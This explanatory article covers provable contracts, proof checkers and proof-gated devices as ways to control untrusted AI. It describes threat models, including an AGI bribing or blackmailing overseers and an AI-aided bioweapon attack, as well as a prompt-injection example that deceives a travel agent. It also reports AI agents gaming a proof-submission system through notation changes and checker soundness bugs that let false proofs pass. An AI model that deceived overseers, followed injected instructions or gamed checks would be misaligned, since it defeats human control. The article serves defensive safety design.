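# Provable contracts and proof-checking hardware for enforcing AI safety

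## What the proposal asks hardware to do

A provable contract is a rule built into a machine, such as a drone, a DNA synthesiser or a computer chip. The machine carries out a command only after checking a mathematical proof that the command complies with the rule. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed such machines as a way to keep control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match human thinking, and of more capable systems that may follow.

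Much safety work consists of training the AI model to behave as people prefer. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this valuable but inadequate, partly because anyone can download an open model and retrain it for harmful purposes. They assume the worst about the AI or its user, and put the safeguard in hardware instead. A computation endangers people only when it leads to a harmful action in the world, and many of the worst actions require a machine.

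In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro explains why he expects another safeguard, liability law, to fail. The threat of lawsuits gives a company a reason to avoid harm only if victims can find out whose system did the damage, and he expects capable AI to hide where it came from. He also considers it inadequate to have a person approve each action, because people think too slowly and an AI could bribe or blackmail them. He would rather have people "define the loop", which means writing the rules in advance and leaving machines to apply them.

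In an earlier version of the plan, engineers would use deliberately limited, provably safe AI systems to prove the safety of stronger successors. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013) compared these limited systems to the wooden form that holds up a stone arch until it is complete. The essay also called for infrastructure to detect dangerous systems, and acknowledged that this pointed towards pervasive surveillance. By 2023 the emphasis had moved to locking the machines that a dangerous system would need.

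### Specification, formal proof and proof checker

A *specification* is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what must or must not happen. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that books a family's holiday and may spend at most 2,000 euros. In symbols the rule is `x.spent ≤ 2000`, which a program can use directly. "Do not harm humans" is not a specification until someone defines "harm" and "human" in the same language. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with properties that are easier to state, such as that nobody can get into a given computer without valid credentials.

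A *formal proof* is a sequence of lines, each of which is either a starting assumption or follows from earlier lines by a fixed logical rule. A *proof checker* is a program or circuit that accepts a proof only if every line meets this condition. It doesn't need to understand the proof's subject, and it can be very small. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) mentioned one written in 350 lines of Python.

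Finding a proof is much harder than checking it, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, while checking involves only one candidate. The proposal therefore lets an AI write a program and its proof, however long and unreadable they are. People remain in charge of the specification, with AI help, and no AI writes the checker.

### The paper's five terms

Tegmark and Omohundro's broadest term, *provably compliant system*, covers any hardware, software, social arrangement or mixture of these that provably meets a formal specification. *Proof-carrying code* is software delivered with a formal proof that running it meets the recipient's specification. The computer scientist George Necula introduced it in the 1990s for modest properties of programs. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to much more ambitious properties, because machine learning can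 now discover proofs too complex for people to write.

A *provable contract* is secure hardware that permits an action only after checking that it complies with a specification. The proposal presents it as a generalisation of the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that transfers cryptocurrency when its coded conditions hold. A provable contract would control whether a robot or a factory can run. A party to an ordinary contract can break it and face a court, whereas the hardware is supposed to make a breach physically impossible. Tegmark similarly said that by "provable" he did not mean able to persuade a judge.

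Tegmark and Omohundro's definition also covers hardware that checks cryptographic signatures rather than formal proofs. A missile that arms itself on receiving the right signature would therefore count as a provable contract, even though the signature establishes only who approved the command and the judgement about safety rests entirely with whoever holds the key. *Proof-gated device* is a narrower term for a device whose actuator, tool or processor cannot act until a proof checker has accepted a proof about the requested action.

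A *provable meta-contract* governs how other provable contracts are created and changed. It might set the voting procedure for amending a contract, or require every contract to obey local law. Under the proposal, the highest-level meta-contract could encode basic human values.

The paper defines the remaining term, *provably compliant hardware*, in two ways. In the running text it means hardware whose operation a provable contract governs. In the table of terms it means hardware that provably meets certain formal specifications, with examples including a lock that opens only with the correct key and a plane that cannot fly into buildings. The lock fits the second definition without checking any proofs. Any compliance comes from its shape and materials, and somebody has to establish that compliance before fitting the lock to a door. A drone with a checking module wired in front of its motors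 would satisfy the first definition even if nobody had proved anything about the module's own circuits.

The scheme needs both a gate in front of the dangerous part and good evidence that the gate is what its designers say it is. The evidence may well be harder to get. In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) suggested a trial project, a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. One sceptical reader liked the idea as a test of the whole approach and offered to bet up to $10,000 that nobody would attempt it, or that any attempt would fail in design, in manufacture or when someone tried to pick the lock.

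### The bioterrorism scenario

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the scheme with a terrorist attack scenario that they credit to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). In the original, which is deliberately vague, a start-up's bioengineering model leaks onto the internet, and an extremist group uses it to design, mass-produce and release a virus. Tegmark and Omohundro add a hired laboratory, drones and an AI-run social-media campaign, which matter because they involve machines and services that could carry a gate.

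| Step in the attack | Where the gate sits | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the virus | Biochemical design software | Proof that the design is safe for humans |
| Running the AI programs | Data-centre GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models | Certification that the program is safe |
| Obtaining the GPUs | Chip factory | Provable safety checks on the chips it sells |
| Making the DNA | DNA synthesiser | Proof of safety |
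| Dispersing the virus | Drone control system | Proof that the flight is safe |
| Spreading the message | Social media | Proof that the account belongs to a human |

In principle, a refusal at any one of five or six points would end the attack, but these points are not independent. A group with a leaked copy of the design software can delete its check, so that check works only if GPUs will not run the altered copy and the group cannot get GPUs without gates. The gates in the synthesiser and the drone would work whatever software designed the virus and wherever that software ran, which is much of the case for putting the rule into hardware.

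Some conditions are also much harder to prove than others. Proving that a drone will stay out of a certain zone is largely a matter of geometry and control, but proving that a new stretch of DNA is safe for humans is much harder. One commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay critical of the programme, argued that such a proof would have to rule out every indirect effect the DNA might have in human biology, and knew of no verification technique that could do anything like that. A ban on a list of known sequences would be easy to state, but it could miss a virus that an AI had just invented.

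### Why the AI need not be trusted

Tegmark and Omohundro sketch a path to safety in three steps: AI discovers useful knowledge and algorithms, AI rewrites them as proof-carrying code, and industry worldwide adopts hardware and operating systems that run only code with a proof that it meets set specifications. The specifications become stricter as the risk grows. The first two steps rely on the third for enforcement. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the third step with drug regulation, where a company must satisfy a regulator before it sells a medicine. Society would still agree on the standards for AI, but enforcement would be automatic, because the law would require makers of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the proof check.

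Under this plan, a gate on a GPU requires a proof about a whole program before the program runs, whereas a gate on a drone or a synthesiser requires a proof about a single action. In the second case, nobody needs to understand the program that proposed the action.

Proofs about whole programs are the more ambitious goal. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful programs people eventually deploy will mostly not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Engineers would instead use networks to learn how to do a task, then extract the result as ordinary code. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI could turn a human-written specification into working code with a valid proof 82% of the time in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those rates cover only programs that somebody could specify, which are far simpler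 than a verified replacement for a large language model would be. The approach also still depends on training neural networks. Training a network means running it, so a GPU that accepted only proof-carrying code could not train one unless the proof concerned the confinement of the training run.

Gating single actions requires less of the AI, because the safety argument doesn't depend on its honesty or goals. A false proof fails the check no matter who wrote it, so the device can accept proofs from any source, including a hostile one. In the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro called it "a hugely important pattern" for a potentially unsafe AI to supply designs or control actions along with proofs, which trusted systems check with little computation before using anything. Ciliberto and colleagues have since built such a gate in software for AI agents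 that make payments and bookings. Users don't need to trust the agent, but they must still trust the checker, the software around it and the descriptions of each tool's real-world effects.

That last item belongs to a wider theory. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, with Tegmark and Omohundro among the co-authors, describe a family of approaches that share three parts:

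- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which supplies a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the model.

The guarantee can hold even if nobody can interpret the AI. However, a verifier's verdict alone cannot stop the AI, and Dalrymple and colleagues leave open which methods should contain it. The 2023 proposal fills that gap with a machine that cannot operate unless the verdict is favourable.

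### What to protect first

Tegmark and Omohundro would secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first. Military personnel currently launch nuclear weapons according to rules in classified manuals. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AGI could persuade, bribe or blackmail those people, and they don't want an AGI to make the decision either. They propose building precisely specified launch conditions into secure hardware so that neither the personnel nor an AGI has that power.

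The next priority is controlling the GPUs that would run AGI, the factories that make them and the factories' supply chains. This control could also limit how fast the most advanced AI develops. Goldhaber and Omohundro imagined that it might lead to GPUs that run only constrained models and to hardware-enforced treaties between governments. The order makes sense if targets are ranked by severity of harm, but they also differ in how easy they are to control, because nuclear weapons are few and already guarded, while GPUs are a commercial product with many owners.

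### What has to hold

The scheme has a large *trusted computing base*, the engineering term for everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. The checker must be sound, so that it never accepts a false proof. The gate must be the only way to control the motor, valve or processor behind it. The model of the world must be accurate, because a proof about a drone's flight is a proof about equations and sensor readings. The chip that runs the checker must have nothing added to its design; Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack in which a rare instruction charges a capacitor hidden in a chip until it opens a back door. The device must resist tampering by someone with physical access to it, or at least erase its secret keys in time (*zeroisation*). Outsiders need evidence that a distant device is running the agreed checker and rules, or they have little reason to keep their own commitments.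 The rules need legitimate authors, and the paper raises the possibility that the first company to build superintelligence might capture its national government. Coverage must be wide enough that an attacker cannot use a machine without a gate. The 2023 paper treats several of these conditions as open research problems, including a formal theory of compliant hardware, proofs that a device will detect tampering, and sensors whose readings people can rely on. On coverage, Omohundro conceded in the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that his designs for a safe end state require every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and that the years before it exists are probably the most dangerous.

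## How a proof is checked and what checking costs

Suppose a drone may fly only on routes that avoid an airport. Its designers have given the checker a list of starting assumptions, including that any route that stays south of the river avoids the airport. The navigation software has added the assumption that the requested route stays south of the river. An AI can then request the flight with a three-line proof, in which `S` stands for "this route stays south of the river" and `A` for "this route avoids the airport".

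| Line | Reason given in the proof | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `S` | Starting assumption | Finds `S` on the list |
| 2. `S → A` (if `S`, then `A`) | Starting assumption | Finds `S → A` on the list |
| 3. `A` | Lines 1 and 2, by the rule "from `X` and `X → Y`, conclude `Y`" | Confirms that line 1 matches the part of line 2 before the arrow, and line 3 the part after it |

The checker then confirms that the last line is `A`, the statement the drone requires, and accepts the proof. If the route crossed the river, `S` would be missing from the list and the check would fail at line 1. The checker only matches symbols, so it offers no protection if an assumption on the list is false.

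Even a proof of only 50 steps is far harder to find by blind search than to check. With ten possible moves at each step, there are 10^50 candidates. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 200 trillion times the age of the universe to try them all, whereas checking one candidate takes about 50 comparisons. Good provers don't search blindly. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that splitting a proof into parts shrinks the search exponentially. Given the right halfway statement, the same computer would have to search two sets of 10^25 candidates and could finish in under eight months.

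An AI may fail to find the proof it needs even when checking that proof would take little computation. For *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026), Shu, Zhao and colleagues built 100 tasks in which an AI agent had to convince a verifier program. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, succeeded on about 62 of them, including 16 of the 24 that used established verification tools. All the tasks were feasible, since the researchers had kept only those that the same model could finish within ten minutes when given a worked solution. On a proof-gated device, failures like these would mean refused commands, some of them safe. Refusing a safe command is usually better than carrying out an unsafe one, but a drone in an emergency has to land even if it cannot prove the landing safe.

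### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee demonstrated proof-carrying code in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). Their test case was the packet filter, a small program that picks out the network messages an application needs. A packet filter runs fastest inside the operating system's kernel, but a faulty or malicious one could corrupt the system's memory. Existing safeguards, such as interpreting the filter step by step or adding checks to its code, slowed it down.

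Under Necula and Lee's scheme, the operating system publishes a safety policy that states which memory a filter may read and write. When a filter arrives, the system computes a logical statement from its machine code. If this statement, the *verification condition*, is true, the code obeys the policy. The filter's author must supply a proof of it. If someone alters the code in transit, the system computes the condition from the altered code, so the old proof can pass only if the new code is also safe. Checking took between one and three milliseconds per filter. The filter then ran without further checks and was faster than filters made safe by the rival methods.

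Those filters were tiny, and generating the proofs was the main practical difficulty. AI has since generated proofs at a much larger scale. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or nearly 1.5 million per library on average. Because the proofs are about compiled code, nobody needs to trust the compiler.

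### How small a checker can be

The 2023 proposal's example of a tiny checker is a verifier for Metamath, a language for writing formal mathematics. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, it has 300 lines of Python, runs in time proportional to the length of the proof, and can check any proof in standard set theory. It can be this short because Metamath proofs spell out every step, so the verifier does little more than substitute expressions for variables and compare the results.

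Many large proofs use richer systems, such as Lean and Rocq (called Coq until 2025). Each has a trusted checker called its *kernel*. Proofs in these systems are shorter and easier to write because they can leave out routine calculations, which the kernel carries out, and use elaborate definitions of data types, which the kernel must check. But the kernels run to thousands of lines. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues considered Coq's underlying logic reliable and its implementation the weak point, reporting that developers had found an average of one critical bug a year.

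Besides the 300 lines, the trusted computing base includes the Python interpreter, the operating system and the processor. Tegmark and Omohundro write of checking proofs on "inexpensive, extremely reliable hardware" but give no example of a chip built for the purpose. The checkers described here are all programs for general-purpose processors. A gate could likewise run a small checker program on a secure chip. A modest precedent is *Bytecode Verification on Java Smart Cards* (2002), in which Xavier Leroy made a checker small enough to fit on a smart card by having another computer first rewrite each program into a form that was easier to check. His checker confirmed only that programs used their data types legally, far less than a provable contract would require.

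A dedicated circuit could check proofs without the interpreter and the operating system. But mistakes in a finished circuit are hard to correct, and the recent history of proof checkers suggests there would be some.

### Soundness bugs and independent checkers

A *soundness bug* lets a checker accept a false proof. A single one can defeat the scheme, because any statement follows from a contradiction, including that a forbidden flight is safe. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), Lean had very few such bugs for many years, but in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. On 22 July, Lean (2026) issued a fix for one that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, so the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs was unaffected.

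Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's creator explained the failure in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). For certain nested data types, the kernel builds an auxiliary definition and checks that. The auxiliary definition left out any parameter that the original never used, so the kernel never checked those parameters. An ill-formed expression hidden in one of them could make the kernel accept a contradiction. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported a minimal example.

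Separately written checkers are supposed to catch such errors. The main one for Lean, nanoda, inspected the parameter that the kernel missed, but a week-old version accepted the file because it still had an unrelated bug that the developers had just fixed. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had ported that code from the kernel. An AI specialised in cybersecurity then found further mistakes in the kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them.

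Ciliberto and colleagues observe that if a device requires several checkers to accept the same statement, only one of them has to be sound. The Collatz file needed two different bugs to get through two checkers. The protection is much weaker when checkers share code or aren't kept up to date, and a gate sealed inside a machine may go years without an update.

Another remedy is to prove that the checker is sound. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura introduced con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory. So if set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm cannot accept a proof of a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof, and con-leche still depends on a compiler and supporting software that could contain bugs. To reduce that risk, Joachim Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the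 programming language Rust and used a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm.

Claude wrote con-leche and its soundness proof under Breitner's close supervision. This breaks Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that no AI may write the checker. The rule looks stricter than necessary if an older, human-written checker has verified the new one, although confidence in the new checker then depends partly on the old one.

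A sound kernel can still check the wrong statement. A submitted Lean file can redefine notation so that what looks like "this payment stays within budget" becomes the trivial statement `True`. Ciliberto and colleagues note that AI agents have already exploited changes of notation in one Lean submission system. They propose that the gate construct the required statement itself, directly in the kernel's language.

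Lean also lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which adds far more software to the trusted computing base. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) uses a bug in a function that cuts up text to produce a bogus proof of the theorem, even though the kernel had no error. Lean lists this reliance among a proof's assumptions, so a gate can refuse any such proof.

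### What the largest proofs cost

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The raw proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The checker Nanoda verified it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds using 80 parallel threads. Another checker, Con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, or about three and a half hours of work for a single thread, and needed about 50 gigabytes of memory. A large server can manage that easily, but a small controller inside a drone or a DNA synthesiser could not hold the file.

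Several checkers initially did not accept the proof, although it was valid. The versions of con-leche and its Rust translation that came with Lean declined it because they did not support one of the proof's data types. Lean4lean hit its default step limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Requiring every checker to accept a proof gives extra protection against false proofs, but a device with that rule would refuse valid proofs whenever any one checker had a limitation like these.

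The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after the release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims: whether the formal statement is correct, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. The checkers worked on an exported file containing only data, because Lean source files can include programs that run during checking. A gate that takes proofs from a hostile AI would need the same precaution.

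On 25 November a version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than half a percent of the original length, and it also passed the checks collected in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Proof length evidently depends heavily on how much effort someone has put into shortening the proof. A device could therefore set a maximum size and leave whoever wants permission to compress the proof. The device needs some limit on size and time anyway, or an attacker could block it by sending an endless proof.

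### Checking in advance and checking on demand

A proof about a whole program needs checking only once. The device can then store a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved program and compare fingerprints each time the program starts. If GPUs ran only approved programs, even a check that took hours would matter little. Any change to the program would require a new check, but the device could reuse its results for unchanged libraries. Lean's separate checkers do not yet work incrementally, and de Moura says the current approach does not scale to the largest collections of proofs, one of which exceeds 50 million lines.

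A proof about a single action, by contrast, depends on the circumstances at the time. If a controller issues 100 commands a second, it has ten milliseconds for each, including the check. Necula and Lee's one to three milliseconds would fit, but their proofs concerned a few dozen machine instructions and did not cover wind or moving obstacles. In the design by Ciliberto and colleagues, the check runs in a separate process while the rest of the system continues to monitor the situation. An accepted proof authorises one action and expires after a set number of control steps. The proof must also cover everything that could change before the action is taken, so slow checking makes it harder to find.

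A compromise is to prove in advance that a simple rule is safe, and then apply the rule to each request. Ciliberto and colleagues show that such a rule can block safe options. Someone with 2,000 euros for a three-night trip could set a limit of 600 euros a night, which provably keeps the total within budget and takes one comparison to enforce. The limit would refuse a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, although the total is only 1,900 euros. A fresh proof for each booking could allow it. Fast machines will probably have to rely on rules prepared in advance, despite this drawback, while a laboratory that waits hours for a DNA order has time for a new proof every time.

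### Formal proofs, signatures and zero-knowledge proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro would let a provable contract accept zero-knowledge proofs as well as formal proofs and digital signatures. A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can check with the matching public key. A *zero-knowledge proof* gives cryptographic evidence that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A laboratory might use one to show that a DNA sequence is not on a list of banned sequences, without disclosing the sequence.

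| | Formal proof | Digital signature | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | The statement follows from the listed assumptions | The holder of the key approved this exact message | A stated computation or condition holds for hidden data |
| Cost of checking | Grows with the length of the proof | Small | Often small, even for a long computation |
| How a false one could pass | A bug in the checker | A stolen key, a bug, or a fast way to solve the underlying problem | A bug, or a fast way to solve the underlying problem |

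The three can also work together. A powerful server could check a long formal proof and sign the result. This would suit a cheap device, but everyone would have to trust the server's owner. Alternatively, the server could send a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the checker and that the checker accepted the formal proof. The device would then not need to trust the server, but it would need a sound verifier for the zero-knowledge proof.

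Such software has bugs too. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes one in OpenVM, a system for producing zero-knowledge proofs that a program ran correctly. One of its libraries accepted a value from the prover without checking it properly, so a dishonest prover could forge the result of a calculation used in many cryptographic schemes. The underlying proof system was sound, and the developers have since fixed the library.

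Signatures and most practical zero-knowledge proofs also depend on *hardness assumptions*, which are conjectures that certain calculations would take too long to be feasible. RSA signatures, for example, are secure only if factoring very large numbers is hard. A formal proof needs no such assumption, because no amount of computing power will produce a valid proof of a false statement from true assumptions and sound rules.

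In October 2026 AI systems refuted several well-known hardness assumptions, including the exponential time hypothesis, which concerned a logic puzzle called 3-SAT (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Common signature schemes don't depend on that hypothesis but on the difficulty of particular problems, such as factoring, at particular key sizes. An attacker could turn forging a signature into a 3-SAT puzzle, but the puzzle would have far more variables than the key has bits, so solving it could take longer than attacking the key directly, even with the new methods. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions about problems that computers could already solve fairly quickly. For one, the running time falls from roughly the square of the input size to the input size to the power 1.9992, which doesn't help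 anyone forge a signature.

These results are still a reason for caution, because they show AI overturning hardness assumptions that many researchers had relied on. A proof-gated device would still face some of this risk, because it would probably use signatures to verify updates to its rules and readings from its sensors. Anyone who could forge these signatures could supply a false assumption for a valid proof.

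## How a proof-gated device handles a command

Ciliberto and colleagues describe every step between an AI agent's request and the resulting action. Their gate, the Airlock, is software, but the same steps would apply to a drone. The agent runs in a sandbox inside the Airlock and can affect the outside world only by calling *tools*, which are routines that the Airlock runs to book a room or send a document, for example. Every call must come with a proof. Anyone may host the Airlock, because both parties can verify remotely which software it is running.

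In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent. The Airlock holds the family's passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros, and the contract sets three conditions that must hold at every moment:

- spending commitments, including fees, total at most 2,000 euros;
- the passport goes only to the designated consulate;
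- every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

No formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties agree in advance on an AI model and a prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock records each rating and reuses it if the agent submits the same evidence again, so the agent cannot get a better score by repeating the request.

### State, constraint, tool model and view

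Four definitions turn this agreement into something a program can enforce.

- The *state*, `s`, records everything relevant to the contract, including the money committed, the bookings, the ratings, the recipients of the passport and the time.
- The *constraint*, `C(s)`, is true when the state meets all the conditions.
- The *tool model*, `D(i, s, s')`, is true when a call with input `i` that starts in state `s` could pass through state `s'`. The model then "admits" `s'`. It has to cover states during the call as well as at the end, and changes that other people cause in the meantime, such as a hotel's cancellation.
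- The *view*, `View(s)`, is the part of the state that the agent can see. Here it includes all the task records and retrieved messages, but not the contents of the passport.

A tool model can be crude. It may admit states that never occur, but it must not leave out any that can.

Suppose the agent has booked the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for the first night at 900 euros. It now requests the second night for up to 500 euros, including fees. Before contacting the hotel, the Airlock adds the full 500 euros to the money committed. The model therefore allows two totals, 900 euros before this entry and 1,400 after it, both within budget. If the Airlock waited for a receipt before recording the expense, the hotel could charge money that the state did not yet include.

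### The statement to prove

For each call, the Airlock constructs a statement that the agent must prove, the *obligation*. With `v` standing for the view that the agent has seen, it reads:

`∀s. (View(s) = v ∧ C(s)) → ((∃s'. D(i, s, s')) ∧ (∀s'. D(i, s, s') → C(s')))`

For every starting state that satisfies the constraint and that the agent cannot rule out from what it sees, the model must allow at least one state during the call, and every state it allows must satisfy the constraint.

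Hidden information makes the obligation harder to meet. If the view showed spending only rounded down to the nearest hundred, an agent that saw 1,400 euros could not rule out 1,499. It could prove that a booking of 501 euros was safe, but not one of 600, even if the true total was 1,400.

Without the requirement that the model admit at least one state, the agent could get approval for a call whose effects nobody had described. If a model admitted no states for some input, the claim "every admitted state satisfies the constraint" would be true automatically, because there would be no state to violate it. The requirement doesn't guarantee that the call will finish, since the admitted state might be one in which the Airlock is still waiting for an answer.

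If the contract starts in a state that satisfies the constraint, and every operation passes only through such states, the constraint holds throughout. This argument doesn't depend on what the agent requests or why.

### A call rejected after a prompt injection

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with an invented session in which the agent downloads its email. In one message, someone claiming to be the visa office asks for the passport to be sent to x@visa.io. The message is a *prompt injection*, text that someone has planted to redirect an AI agent. The agent is deceived and asks the Airlock to send the passport to that address.

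In the model of the sending tool, there is a possible state in which that address has received the passport. That state would break the constraint, so the obligation is false and a sound checker will not accept any proof of it. The Airlock blocks the call even though it has not identified the email as an attack. The agent also cannot attach the passport to an ordinary email, because the file never reaches the agent and every tool that can send it records the recipient.

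The gate handles the agency's conflict of interest the same way. The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Airlock refuses the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agreed procedure then gives the hotel a rating of 5.

A prompt injection could still do damage that the contract doesn't forbid. For example, it might persuade the agent to choose an overpriced hotel that has a good rating and fits the budget. Private information can also leak if the agent runs on an outside company's servers, because that company receives whatever the agent reads.

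### What happens while the checker works

The state may change while the agent looks for a proof and the Airlock checks it. *Agents as Software* (2026), a research agenda on agent reliability, describes an agent that looks up an order early in a session and acts on it after the order has changed. A proof about the old state would then be useless.

The Airlock handles this by publishing numbered views and running its own routine, the *control step*, between the agent's calls. Each request specifies the view it relies on and the number of control steps, `n`, that its proof should remain valid for. The agent must prove a *delayed obligation*, which is that the call meets the two requirements above from every state reachable within `n` control steps. The Airlock rejects the request if another of the agent's calls has run since the specified view, because the proof covers only changes during control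 steps.

The allowance is measured in steps rather than seconds, so the control step's model must limit how much can change during each step, such as how far a price can rise.

A control step can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues explain the choice with a cloud computing budget, where jobs add to the bill until they stop. Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the jobs cost 2 euros a minute, stopping them takes up to 10 minutes, and the control step normally waits 5 minutes. Stopping can add 20 euros, so the constraint is that the bill plus a 20-euro reserve must not exceed 1,000 euros. At 970 euros, the control step can safely wait once more. Five minutes later the bill may be 980 euros, and the control step has to stop the jobs, which brings the bill to at most 1,000 euros. The agent can never spend the reserve, because any call that used part of it would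 break the constraint.

The parties verify once, before the contract starts, that the control step preserves the constraint from every state that satisfies it. The control step can then act immediately, without a new proof.

### Payment on proof of completion

The Airlock holds the agency's 300 euros in *escrow*, meaning that it keeps the money as a third party until the work is complete. For the tool that releases the money, the obligation is to prove that the tool's model admits at least one state. The model does so only if the trip has confirmed bookings for all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa. From any other starting state, it admits none, so the obligation is false. In the example session, the agent asks for payment while the visa is still pending, and the Airlock refuses. Once the visa arrives, the agent proves the job is complete and the Airlock releases the money.

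The family doesn't have to approve the payment, so it cannot withhold the fee for finished work. The agency cannot collect the fee early. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the control step ends the contract and refunds the money. The design guarantees that either the payment or the refund begins by the deadline, but not that a bank will complete the transfer.

### What the guarantee assumes

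The theorems hold for every agent, including a malicious one, under seven assumptions.

| Assumption | In the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The checker is sound | It never accepts a proof that a forbidden booking is allowed |
| The tool models are complete | No booking has an effect that its model omits |
| The start and the control steps are safe | The contract begins within its conditions, and the control step never breaks them |
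| The Airlock runs as designed | The booking it makes is the one in the proof |
| The records match the world | The hotel never charges more than the recorded limit |
| The constraint is adequate | The three conditions secure the protection that the family specified |
| The agent is isolated | It has no access to the payment credentials except through the tools |

The first four assumptions establish that the recorded state always satisfies the constraint. The next two extend this guarantee to actual money and passports. Isolation lets engineers justify the tool models once and reuse them for any agent. If the agent could also pay a hotel directly, the models would have to cover every payment it might make, and the gate might be unable to approve anything.

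Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised the framework in Lean, but they have not measured how well it works in practice. They say an evaluation would need to test whether contracts capture what people want, whether agents find proofs before the allowance expires, and whether the system does useful work at an acceptable cost. For example, a contract could require a flight and a hotel but omit the requirement that their dates match. An evaluation would also have to count refused calls, since a gate that refused everything would never break the constraint. Shu and colleagues recorded failed proof attempts, which suggest that unnecessary refusals could be common, although proofs for many bookings need only simple arithmetic. The theory so far covers one agent under one contract.

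### Gates that decide by rule

Most gates for AI agents use a *policy engine* rather than formal proofs. The engine applies fixed rules to decide whether a tool call may run. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes several such systems. One of them, Progent, checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a written policy. Another, ToolGate, also sets conditions that a tool's result must meet before the system relies on it.

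A rule that checks each call separately can miss a cumulative problem. *Agents as Software* describes a shopping agent that adds acceptable items one at a time until the total exceeds the budget. A limit on each purchase can prevent this, but it may also block safe choices, as the cap of 600 euros a night did in the earlier holiday example. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, given the same models and information, any safe rule approves only calls that meet their obligation. For some contracts, no program can determine in every case whether the obligation is true, so every safe rule must refuse some safe calls. A proof gate can still approve one of these calls if somebody finds a proof.

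For the travel contract, a policy engine could make exactly the right decisions without searching for proofs. It would keep a running total, check the list of approved recipients and look up the ratings. But somebody would first have to work out those rules and show that they are sufficient. The proof gate is more useful when safe actions are too varied for anyone to write a good rule in advance.

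"Proof" has a looser meaning in some systems. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, another 2026 proposal, it means structured evidence, such as a receipt showing that someone approved an action. A receipt is useful for an audit, but it doesn't establish what the action will do.

### Gates that change the command

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gate that can replace an unacceptable command instead of refusing it. The gate sits between the AI and a machine's controls, on separate hardware. It applies rules that an authority has digitally signed, and the AI supplies no proof. If an AI driver requests too sharp a turn for the car's speed, the gate substitutes the sharpest turn that the rules allow. It can also substitute a command to do nothing.

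The paper includes a formal argument that only acceptable commands reach the machine. Much of it uses signatures to show that the module and rules in use are the ones that people signed. The claim that the resulting commands are acceptable depends on an assumption that some set of rules turns every possible command into an acceptable one in every situation. For a car in traffic, finding such rules is most of the safety problem. The argument also excludes physical attacks, and the nine attack paths that Wang and colleagues consider do not include false sensor readings.

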